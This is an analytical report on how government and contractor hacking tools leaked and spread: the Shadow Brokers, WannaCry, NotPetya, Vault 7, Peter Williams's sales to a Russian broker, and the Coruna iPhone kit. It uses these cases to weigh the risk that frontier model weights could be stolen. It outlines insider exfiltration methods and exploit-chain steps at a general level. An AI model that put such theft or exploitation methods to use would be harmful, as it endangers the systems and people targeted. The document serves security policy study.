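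The group also posted an encrypted file of further tools and invited bids for the password. It wanted one million bitcoin, then worth more than $500 million. Fortune (2016) reported that many people suspected the auction was a ploy for attention. Bids never came close to the target, and in January 2017 the group tried again with a list that offered dozens of tools by name. In April it gave the password away (Malwarebytes, *ShadowBrokers fails to collect 1M bitcoins*, 2017).

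On April 14, 2017, the group published the Windows tools, including EternalBlue. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) warned that they might pose a critical threat to personal and organizational systems. But Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind EternalBlue on March 14, so its customers had 31 days to install it before the exploit became public.

Microsoft issued the patch after the NSA warned it about the flaw. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* relays a Washington Post account based largely on anonymous employees and officials. The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Early versions often crashed the target's computer, so hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials wondered whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One employee said that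 if a target discovered the exploit and turned it on the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". The agency still didn't tell Microsoft until it learned that the exploit had been stolen.

The date of the NSA's warning to Microsoft is not public. A former senior official told the Post that after the first release in August 2016, the administration decided to alert the affected companies because the tools had lost much of their intelligence value. If the NSA told Microsoft about EternalBlue then, the company took seven months to fix it. If the agency waited until the Shadow Brokers listed their tools in January, Microsoft took at most nine weeks, and the NSA had risked someone using the exploit for five months. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) points out that the January list must at least have shown the agency what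 was coming. Microsoft canceled its regular February patches for the first time and gave no clear reason.

Neither the NSA nor Microsoft explained any of this to the people who had to install the patch. Microsoft credited no one with finding the flaw. On the day of the April release, it said that only reporters had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers", according to Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017). That could be literally true if the NSA had reported the flaw without mentioning the theft. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the agency had been right to tell Microsoft, but that no senior official had warned the public how serious the flaw was.

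The warning still prevented a much worse outcome. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) covers twelve of the leaked exploits. Nine used flaws Microsoft had already patched, and the other three didn't work on any version of Windows it still supported. Five of the nine patches dated from 2014 or earlier, so those exploits were obsolete long before the group published them. The other four, including EternalBlue, would have worked against a great many up-to-date computers if Microsoft had not released its patch in March.

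### How the tools got out

One explanation is that an NSA operative left the tools on an outside computer. Hackers often work through such a machine, called a staging server, so that their target cannot trace them, and they may copy their tools to it. The American cryptographer Schneier (2017), in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, describes this as a common guess about the first release. He thought Russia was the most likely culprit but acknowledged that this was a guess.

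*The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, a legal case summary by De Tomas Colatin, cites a September 2016 Reuters investigation that supports the guess about the server. Reuters' sources said an NSA employee or contractor had left tools exposed about three years earlier and had admitted the mistake soon afterwards. The agency watched for signs of anyone else using the tools, saw none, and didn't warn the manufacturers. If this account is right, the NSA knew of the danger for years and relied on its own ability to spot misuse.

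The first release is more likely than the April 2017 one to have come from a staging server. The later files included internal presentations and notes about operations against banks, which an operative would have had little reason to put on a machine used for break-ins. Some of the material may therefore have come from the NSA's own network, or from someone who had taken it home.

Two people are known to have taken NSA material home in those years. One was Harold Martin, a contractor who worked for at least seven companies and several government agencies between 1993 and 2016. He held clearances up to Top Secret and Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is restricted to people cleared for a particular compartment. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, he stole classified papers and files for nearly twenty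 years and kept them in his house and car.

The FBI searched Martin's home on August 27, 2016, two weeks after the first release. Politico later reported that he had drawn attention because of cryptic Twitter messages sent to researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, shortly before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The messages came from an account that investigators linked to Martin, and one read "Shelf life, three weeks".

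The court case did not connect Martin with the Shadow Brokers, although the timing is suspicious. The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2019) records a guilty plea to one count of willfully retaining national defense information. DW reported that the judge acknowledged there was no evidence Martin had meant to pass anything on, and officials never found proof that he had shared the material, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). The Shadow Brokers also kept posting messages signed with their cryptographic key while he was in custody. Someone could still have copied files from him without his knowledge, but there is no public evidence of this.

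Nghia Pho worked as a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that broke into foreign networks. From 2010 to March 2015 he took home Top Secret material on paper and in digital form. A court sentenced him to 66 months in prison, and the US Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison* quotes a prosecutor as saying he had forced the NSA "to abandon important initiatives". Press reports in 2017 said Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's antivirus program to find NSA files on a worker's home computer and had then stolen them. Later reports identified the worker as Pho. Kaspersky said that its software had picked up the files automatically and that the company had deleted them. The Justice Department's account mentions neither Kaspersky nor the Shadow Brokers.

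A jury convicted a former CIA employee over the Vault 7 leak, but no court has convicted anyone of stealing or publishing the Shadow Brokers' files. The Shadow Brokers case therefore does not prove that either insiders or outside hackers are the main danger. It does show that two people with the highest clearances could each take secrets out of the building for years.

Martin's case also suggests that the size of a model's weights may not expose a thief. Prosecutors said early on that investigators had seized about 50 terabytes of data from him, far more than the weights of a large model. Much of it may have been harmless, and he had two decades to collect it. Even so, one patient person could take home a file of a terabyte or two.

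### What EternalBlue did

Windows computers in an office share files and printers by sending each other messages. An old version of this system contained a flaw. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), an attacker could run code on a vulnerable computer by sending it specially crafted messages. EternalBlue used that flaw. The attacker needed no password, and the victim did not have to open an attachment or click a link.

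Most attacks need a person to make a mistake, which limits how fast they spread. With EternalBlue, an attacker could write a worm, a program that breaks into one computer, looks for others with the same flaw and copies itself to each of them. If, hypothetically, the number of infected machines doubled every ten minutes, a single infection would become more than 260,000 in three hours.

A former NSA hacker, quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2020), compared using EternalBlue to "fishing with dynamite". The NSA's rules had required it to choose targets one by one, but nothing in the code enforced that restraint. Other people began using the leaked tools, and within two weeks of the April release, scans found DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor that EternalBlue could install, on more than 200,000 computers.

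### WannaCry

On May 12, 2017, 28 days after the release, somebody launched WannaCry, a worm that combined EternalBlue with ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, reports that the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Microsoft's *WannaCry ransomware attack* (2017) puts the total at over 300,000 in more than 150 countries.

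The worm badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), though it did not specifically target it. Of the 236 trusts that run the NHS's hospitals and other services, 34 had infected computers that staff could no longer use, and another 46 reported disruption, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000, based on the usual number of follow-up visits. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent appointment canceled. NHS organizations reported no harm to patients, and none paid the ransom. The health department later estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million, mostly for repairing and improving computer systems after the attack.

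On the first evening, a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" in the worm that stopped it from locking more computers. The attack could otherwise have been much worse. The NHS later identified another 92 organizations whose computers had tried to contact the kill switch's web address, though some may have been investigating the worm.

In December 2017 the US government blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack. The homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, said at the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017) that intermediaries had carried it out at the direction of North Korea's government. He cited links to North Korea's earlier tools and methods but kept some of the evidence secret. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and agreed. Bossert wrote that the attack had "cost billions",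 according to Reuters' *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber Attack* (2017), but gave no breakdown. The Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer the following year.

WannaCry is the clearest example on record of proliferation from a government store, because an earlier version shows how much less the attackers could do without the leaked exploit. The American security company Symantec found that attackers had used almost the same ransomware in February 2017, when it spread with stolen passwords. It infected about a hundred computers in one organization, and the attackers used it only a few more times before May. The main change in the May version was EternalBlue, which let them lock hundreds of thousands of computers.

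The patch would also have stopped the worm. The National Audit Office reported that every infected NHS organization had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which had a fix available, and the NHS's technology agency had sent alerts about it on March 17 and April 28. Better-managed firewalls would have kept the worm out even without the patch. Before the attack, the agency had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. Bossert similarly said that the pattern of damage worldwide followed the quality of people's defenses rather than the attacker's intentions.

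The NSA had known about the flaw for more than five years. Its defenders can fairly say that victims had two months to protect themselves, but victims would have had years to install a patch if the agency had told Microsoft at the start. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. A patch in 2012 would have covered those machines. The March 2017 patch did not, and Microsoft released one for them only after the attack had begun.

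### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, 74 days after the leak, a second worm, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine. The attackers had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used its updates to deliver the worm to customers. NotPetya was meant to destroy data. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers had built in no workable way to restore the files.

In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. In October 2020 the Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other attacks. Microsoft saw the malware on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries on the first day. Those early figures are a poor guide to the total, since the Danish shipping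 company Maersk alone had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers.

The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Bossert, by then out of office, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in Wired. The government has not published the assessment or its method. Greenberg also listed losses for six companies:

| Company | Loss (millions of dollars) |
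|---|---|
| Merck | 870 |
| FedEx, through TNT Express | 400 |
| Saint-Gobain | 384 |
| Maersk | 300 |
| Mondelez | 188 |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 129 |

These losses add up to about $2.3 billion. The rest of the $10 billion estimate would have to come from thousands of smaller victims, from Ukraine, and from customers whose goods arrived late or not at all, which is plausible but hard to check. Even the figures for single companies vary. Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, while the 2020 indictment put the combined losses of Merck, TNT Express and an American hospital group at nearly $1 billion. A total in the billions of dollars is well supported, but the $10 billion figure is an informed guess.

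NotPetya depended much less on the NSA's tools than WannaCry did. It entered Ukrainian companies through accounting software. Once inside a network, it spread using EternalBlue and another leaked exploit, EternalRomance, but it also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others. A company that had patched nearly all its machines could still lose them if one unpatched computer held an administrator's password. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many machines were infected through the exploits and how many through stolen passwords.

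Without the leak, the GRU could still have attacked Ukraine through M.E.Doc, and the worm might have spread widely using passwords alone. The exploits probably helped it spread faster and enter networks where it found no useful password. Attributing the full $10 billion in damage to the NSA's lost tools therefore overstates the agency's responsibility.

The two attacks compare as follows.

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
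|---|---|---|
| Days from leak to attack | 28 | 74 |
| Days from patch to attack | 59 | 105 |
| State blamed by the US and UK | North Korea | Russia |
| First way in | The leaked exploit | Updates to accounting software |
| Means of spreading | The leaked exploit | Two leaked exploits and stolen passwords |
| Effect of patching | Would have stopped it | Would have slowed it |

In February 2022, almost five years after the patch, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies until August to install the update, according to Intruder's *CVE-2017-0144*. The list was only a few months old, so the date doesn't mean that attacks had just resumed. But the government evidently thought that some of its own machines might still lack the fix.

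### Rivals who had the tools before the leak

Two later discoveries showed that some NSA tools had spread before the Shadow Brokers published anything. In May 2019 Symantec reported that Buckeye, a Chinese hacking group, had begun using a version of the DoublePulsar backdoor in March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 release. Its targets were in Hong Kong and Belgium, and later in Luxembourg, Vietnam and the Philippines. US prosecutors had linked Buckeye to a company in Guangzhou.

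Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar worked on newer versions of Windows than the one that later leaked, and it had an extra layer of disguise. The group delivered it with its own exploit tool, which combined one of the flaws behind EternalRomance with another that Microsoft didn't patch until 2019. Symantec found no sign that Buckeye had the NSA's wider software for managing attacks, which suggests that the group had obtained only a few tools. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely captured the network traffic from an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. Theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider fitted the technical evidence less well.

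In February 2021 the Israeli company Check Point described a similar case. Microsoft had patched a Windows flaw in March 2017 after the American weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin caught someone using it. The exploit for this flaw, which Check Point named Jian, let an intruder already inside a computer take full control of it. Microsoft had attributed the exploit to a Chinese group called APT31. When Check Point compared Jian with the Shadow Brokers' files, it found that Jian was a copy of EpMe, an NSA exploit from 2013. APT31 had made its copy in 2014 and used it from at least 2015.

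Check Point suggested that APT31 might have captured EpMe when the NSA attacked a Chinese target, when the NSA attacked a network that APT31 was also watching, or when APT31 broke into the NSA's own attack systems. The first two explanations do not require any failure of storage. Because Lockheed Martin reported the exploit, Check Point suspected that the Chinese group had used it against an American target, which is what the NSA employee had feared would happen with EternalBlue.

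Both findings are inferences from code, and neither company could see how the Chinese groups got their copies. But the shared code and the dates are hard to explain as coincidence. An exploit has to reach the target's computer to work, so every use gives a skilled defender a chance to copy it. Even perfect security at the NSA would not have prevented this. Exploits that an agency writes with a frontier model carry the same risk, whether the agency holds the model's weights or uses the developer's interface. The risk grows with the number of operations.

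### How the United States decides what to disclose

Work on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, began in 2008, and the White House published a detailed set of rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. In outline:

1. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public and the maker reports it to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat.
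2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they agree with the first agency's recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.
3. Agencies that disagree have seven business days to reach a consensus.
4. If they fail, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the departments of Commerce, Energy, State and the Treasury as well as the CIA and the Pentagon.
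5. If the decision is to disclose, the maker should hear within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The officials weigh how widely people use the software and how much harm the flaw could do against questions such as "How badly do we need the intelligence". Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* quotes that question from an earlier description of the process. The officials also consider whether anyone else is likely to find the flaw. The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for flaws that it thinks only the United States can exploit. Buckeye and Jian show how that judgment can go wrong. A rival that can't find a flaw alone may still be able to copy an exploit after someone uses it on them.

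Michael Rogers, the NSA's director in 2015, said that the agency disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review. The other 9% included some that the makers had fixed before the NSA told them, so the agency kept less than 9%. These percentages don't reflect how much damage each flaw could do. WannaCry needed only one of the flaws that the NSA had kept, the one that EternalBlue exploited.

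The rules also have gaps. The government can agree with a foreign partner or a company not to disclose a flaw, so a firm that sells the government an exploit may be able to keep the flaw out of the process. A bill to put the process into law failed in 2017, so each administration can rewrite it. The public learns little about the results. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, including ten it had reviewed and withheld in earlier years, but the number it was still withholding remained secret.

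The NSA has shown some signs of changing its practice. In January 2020 it reported a serious flaw in Windows 10 to Microsoft and, for the first time, took public credit. MIT Technology Review's *The NSA found a dangerous flaw in Windows* calls this a victory for the agency's new defensive directorate and suggests the NSA would once have kept such a flaw for its own use. But one well-publicized disclosure doesn't show how the agency treats the flaws it values most.

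### How long a secret exploit stays secret

The case for keeping a flaw secret is stronger if nobody else is likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND had a rare chance to measure that likelihood in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that an unnamed private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked when, if ever, each flaw became public.

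The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. Building a working exploit from a known flaw took a median of 22 days, so a flaw can become dangerous soon after someone else finds it.

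In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,000 flaws in web browsers and Android phones and reached a higher figure. They estimated that a second person finds 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year. The figures differ partly because many people search for flaws in browsers, while the RAND data came from specialists who chose targets for their value in attacks. The NSA's stockpile probably resembles the RAND sample more closely, though neither team had access to it.

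Small yearly rates add up when an agency keeps a flaw for a long time. If other people have a chance *r* of finding it in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that they find it within *t* years is

$$1-(1-r)^t.$$

The NSA held EternalBlue for at least five years. At RAND's annual rediscovery rate of 5.7%, the chance of someone else finding such a flaw within five years is about 25%. At the rates from Herr and colleagues, it is between 56% and 67%. Even an agency that prevents every leak should therefore expect others to find some of its secret flaws within a few years.

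The true risk is higher than the RAND figure, because Ablon and Bogart could count only flaws that became public. A foreign intelligence service that finds a flaw, or copies an exploit as Buckeye and APT31 seem to have done, has every reason to keep it secret. Both studies also predate AI models that can search software for flaws by themselves. As more people get such models, they will probably find hidden flaws sooner, leaving an agency that keeps a flaw secret less time before somebody uses it against the agency's own country.

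## How insiders took tools from the CIA and a US contractor

The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools, but in two other US cases courts have established who took the material and how. Joshua Schulte copied the CIA's archive of hacking tools in 2016 and gave it to WikiLeaks. Peter Williams, a manager at a defense contractor, sold exploits to a Russian broker from 2022 to 2025. Both men took the files from isolated networks meant to keep outsiders out.

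### Schulte and Vault 7

Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence from 2012 to 2016. The center's developers kept their source code and manuals on a closed network called DevLAN. In early 2016 Schulte fell out with a colleague, and managers moved him to another branch. According to prosecutors, he then restored his lost administrator rights to a project. His managers noticed, warned him and took such rights away from all the developers, but he had secretly left an administrator session open on one of the servers.

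On April 20, 2016, after his colleagues had gone home, he used that session to restore his rights and copy backups of the entire tool archive. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. Prosecutors said he sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer. He left the CIA that November.

WikiLeaks began publishing the material on March 7, 2017, under the name Vault 7. The first batch contained 8,761 documents and files, and WikiLeaks released 25 more batches by November. The documents described ways to break into iPhones, Android phones, Windows computers and Samsung televisions. Most of the material was manuals, notes and pages from an internal wiki. WikiLeaks held back most of the working code and said it would not distribute "armed" cyberweapons for the time being. It made a few exceptions, including the source code of Hive, a system for controlling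 programs that the CIA had hidden on other people's computers.

That restraint is probably the main reason why Vault 7 did not lead to an attack like WannaCry. The Shadow Brokers published exploits that anyone could run, while a criminal who read the CIA's manuals still had to find the flaw and write the code. Manufacturers could use the documents too. Cisco studied them and within ten days had found a serious flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches.

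There is little evidence of later misuse. In January 2023 researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 described xdr33, a program built from the leaked Hive code. They had caught it in October 2022 but couldn't identify its users. No public evidence links Vault 7 to a large criminal campaign, though this doesn't rule out less visible use by other states. WikiLeaks also presumably still had the code it didn't publish, on computers whose security outsiders couldn't check.

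### What the CIA's own review found

A CIA task force finished its review of the leak in October 2017. Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version in June 2020, after the Justice Department had used it as evidence in Schulte's trial. The task force wrote that the center had built cyberweapons "at the expense of securing their own systems" and called its daily security practices "woefully lax". Its main findings were:

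- The CIA had not compartmented most of its sensitive cyberweapons.
- Users shared administrator passwords.
- Nothing effective stopped people from copying files to removable drives.
- Users could reach old data indefinitely.
- The network lacked monitoring of users' activity and reliable server logs.

The CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, nearly eleven months later. The task force admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state and nobody had published them, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". This seriously complicates estimating *q* from known leaks. Tools that a foreign service steals and uses sparingly may never become public, so a count of public cases gives only the minimum number of thefts.

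The task force couldn't tell how much Schulte had taken, either. It estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A large model's weights would fit well within that range. The size of the weights can expose a thief only if someone records what leaves the network, and the CIA's hackers had not been doing so.

The task force concluded with "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the final versions of the tools, which was better protected than the rest of the archive. This conclusion is tentative because it rests partly on what WikiLeaks had published by then.

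The poor records also made Schulte harder to convict. His lawyers argued that the network was so insecure that many other people could have taken the files. In March 2020 the jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but couldn't agree on the theft charges. A second jury convicted him of the main charges in July 2022. In February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak but partly for possessing child sexual abuse images. Prosecutors put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars. Furman thought the full damage would probably never be known but had no doubt it was massive.

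### How Williams sold exploits to Russia

Schulte was an angry employee who wanted publicity or revenge. Williams wanted money, and his managers trusted him enough to put him in charge of investigating the theft.

Williams worked for Trenchant, a division of the American defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds zero-days, writes exploits for them and sells the exploits to the United States and close allies. Williams, an Australian, had earlier worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA. He became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, two and a half years after he began stealing from it.

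The fullest account of the thefts is Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on the statement of offense prosecutors filed in court. In April 2022, Williams opened an email account under the name "John Taylor" and contacted a Russian company that buys exploits. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an isolated network, so he copied the files to a portable hard drive at its offices in Washington and Sydney. He then used his own computer to remove anything that pointed to him or his employer, and sent the encrypted code to Russia.

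Williams signed a separate contract for each tool. The first was worth about $240,000. The buyer promised $2 million in a contract from December 2023 and $500,000 in the last, from June 2025. It paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and the rest in installments if the code kept working. Buyers of stolen software normally have to manage without the maker's help, but Williams, a senior employee of the maker, agreed in at least one case to provide three months of support at $10,000 a month.

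The contracts were worth up to $4 million in total, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, and he received $1.3 million. He spent it on a house, watches, jewelry and vacations costing more than $715,000. According to Zero Day, prosecutors said that Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same years, but his lawyer and family told the court that he was depressed and had money troubles.

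### How the FBI caught him

In October 2024 Trenchant learned, apparently from the FBI, that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. The company opened an investigation and had Williams oversee the person conducting it. They concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network, and found only that a former employee had once connected to the internet from a device that should have stayed offline.

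In February 2025 Williams suspended an employee in London by video call. The company later fired the man. Colleagues told him the company suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser, which he denied. Zero Day raises the possibility that Williams was shifting the blame, but the court records don't settle whether he was. Prosecutors said only that Williams stood by while a subordinate was blamed for what Williams had done.

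The FBI was running its own inquiry. In July 2025 agents asked Williams how someone might steal code from the isolated network without setting off alarms. He replied that the thief had most likely copied it to a phone or an external drive, which was close to his own method. Days or weeks earlier, he had delivered another exploit to the Russians. In August agents confronted him with evidence, and he confessed. Neither the agents nor the prosecutors have publicly described that evidence. As far as the public record shows, the theft came to light because the stolen code turned up abroad, not through an alarm inside the company.

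Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets and admitted taking at least eight "cyber-exploit components". On February 24, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors wanted. His lawyer had argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that Williams had sold only those he thought least likely to do harm.

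Williams received seven years and Schulte forty, partly because of that legal status. Williams faced a maximum of ten years on each count because the government charged him with stealing from a company rather than with espionage. A contractor's copy of a frontier model could fall under either kind of law, depending on whether the government classified it.

### The loss and the sanctions

The Justice Department has repeatedly put the loss at $35 million. Its *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* quotes US attorney Jeanine Pirro as saying the thefts caused "over $35 million of loss". The number seems to come from Williams himself, who told the FBI that two of the tools alone had cost Trenchant about that much. Prosecutors then asked for $35 million in restitution. The judge ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, on top of the $1.3 million he had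 already agreed to pay. The companies' estimates are sealed, so $35 million is best treated as a claim.

The figure measures lost business, not harm to the people whom buyers hacked. Pirro said foreign attackers had "likely used" the exploits against many victims, but the government hasn't named any.

On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury and State departments announced sanctions against the buyer, Operation Zero. Sergey Zelenyuk owns the St. Petersburg company, which advertises to the Russian government and others. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* calls the measures the first use of a law against foreign theft of American intellectual property. The sanctions also covered several of Zelenyuk's associates, including a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware, according to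 Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

The Treasury said that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. He later sold the Russians at least one more tool.

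### Coruna and its successive users

A week after the sentencing, Google gave the clearest public description yet of what can happen to an exploit after its first owner loses control of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones running iOS 13.0, released in September 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023. The exploits form five complete chains. A chain is a series of exploits that each defeat one of the phone's defenses, and Coruna chooses the chain that fits the victim's phone. An attack works roughly as follows:

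1. The victim opens a web page that contains a hidden frame. A script in the frame identifies the phone's model and version of iOS. It stops if the user is browsing privately or has turned on Lockdown Mode, Apple's high-security setting.
2. An exploit for WebKit, the engine of the Safari browser, lets the attacker run code inside the browser.
3. Further exploits break out of the browser and take control of the kernel, the core of the operating system.
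4. The kit installs a program that steals data and can download extra modules.

Google saw three groups use the kit in 2025.

| When Google saw it | User | Method |
|---|---|---|
| February | Customer of an unnamed surveillance company | Highly targeted attacks |
| Summer | Suspected Russian espionage group | Compromised Ukrainian websites that attacked selected iPhone users in one area |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | Fake finance and cryptocurrency websites that attacked any vulnerable iPhone |

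Each group was less selective than the one before. The criminals used the kit with a program that searched the phone for bank details and the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, with modules for 18 wallet apps. The program's log messages were in Chinese, and Google thought a language model might have written some of its comments, whereas the kit's documentation was in native English. So the criminals probably added a fairly ordinary stealing program to exploits they could not have written themselves.

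Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, but the criminals still found enough people who hadn't updated their phones.

iVerify, an American company that sells phone security, had been studying the same kit. Its chief product officer told CyberScoop that the attack had affected at least 42,000 devices. According to WIRED, iVerify worked with a partner that could see network traffic and estimated the number from connections to a server that controlled infected phones in the Chinese criminals' campaign. That method covers only one campaign, so it leaves out the Ukrainian victims and anyone the first customer attacked. It could also err in the other direction, because the researchers counted connections and did not examine 42,000 phones. The figure is a reasonable guess at the scale of one operation. It is also much smaller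 than the number of computers that WannaCry infected, though very large for an attack on iPhones.

### The second-hand market

Google said it did not know how the kit passed between users, but that its spread "suggests an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". One kit with three users is limited evidence for a market. The Williams case makes the idea more credible, because a broker in that case bought stolen exploits and resold them.

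In 2023, Operation Zero advertised payments of $200,000 to $20 million for certain phone exploits. A government that pays such prices wants an exploit that nobody else has and that still works on fully updated phones. Once Apple fixes the flaw, or the government has finished with the exploit, the code is worth much less to that government but may still be valuable to a thief targeting people who haven't updated their phones. Even a buyer who pays for exclusive use cannot check whether the seller has sold another copy.

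iVerify's *First Known Mass iOS Attack* (2026) makes a broader claim, that once someone sells an exploit, "control over the end customer is lost". That is too strong as a general rule, since many government exploits have presumably stayed with their buyers. But iVerify is right that promises about use don't bind anyone further down the chain. The Russian broker had no duty to the customers for whom Trenchant had written the code.

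### Three claims about Coruna's origin

News reports have tended to combine the two stories, saying that an American contractor built Coruna, that the contractor was Trenchant, and that Williams sold it to the Russians. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

**An American contractor built Coruna.** Google named neither a company nor a country. iVerify pointed to the United States, but with varying confidence. Its announcement on March 3, 2026, mentioned "some evidence" that the kit was a leaked US government framework, while iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), dated the same day, states that it was "Built by the United States". The company's co-founder, Rocky Cole, told WIRED that the kit had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government. The documentation is in native English, which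 fits an American developer but would also fit a British or Australian one.

The best technical evidence concerns Operation Triangulation, a campaign exposed by Kaspersky in June 2023 that had infected the iPhones of dozens of its employees. Coruna exploits two of the same flaws. Kaspersky at first considered this insufficient to link the two, because other people had written their own exploits for those flaws after the flaws became public. It then collected Coruna's files from websites that were still active. *Coruna* (Kaspersky, 2026) reported that one of the five kernel exploits was an updated version of the one from Triangulation, and that the other four shared its code. Kaspersky was "confident" that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both.

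This makes a common author very likely, but it doesn't identify the author's country. The Russian government accused the United States of Triangulation, and the NSA declined to comment. Kaspersky has not named a state. The accusation comes from a rival government, so it is weak evidence on its own. Together with iVerify's comparison and former employees' statements, it still makes an American origin the most likely explanation.

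**The contractor was Trenchant.** The evidence comes mainly from two former L3Harris employees who spoke to TechCrunch. They said Trenchant had developed Coruna "at least in part", according to the passage in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Both knew the company's iPhone tools and asked for anonymity because they weren't authorized to talk about their work. Schneier introduced the passage by calling Coruna "definitely of US origin", but two anonymous sources aren't enough to make that certain.

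The exploits' code names are very weak evidence for the employees' account. Several are birds, including Cassowary, Sparrow and Terrorbird, but programmers often choose bird names. Azimuth, one of the two companies that L3Harris bought to create Trenchant, used the name Condor for the exploit that unlocked the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone in 2016, according to the Washington Post. Neither Google nor Kaspersky has confirmed that Trenchant was involved.

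No public document establishes that Coruna leaked through Williams's sale. Court records don't specify what the eight components were, and the statements from Trenchant and the intelligence agencies about the damage are sealed. The evidence is circumstantial. Williams sold Trenchant's exploits to a broker with Russian government customers, and a suspected Russian espionage group was using Coruna by the summer of 2025. The broker resold what it bought, and criminals had the kit a few months later.

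The dates also roughly fit. Kaspersky found that the code checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in late 2023. Someone therefore copied this version between about December 2023 and the end of 2025, when criminals were using it. Williams signed his $2 million contract on December 4, 2023. Apple released iOS 17.2 a week later, so he could not have delivered this version the day he signed unless the developers had been working from a test release. But his contracts included rewards for keeping the tools working, so he might have sent it later as an update.

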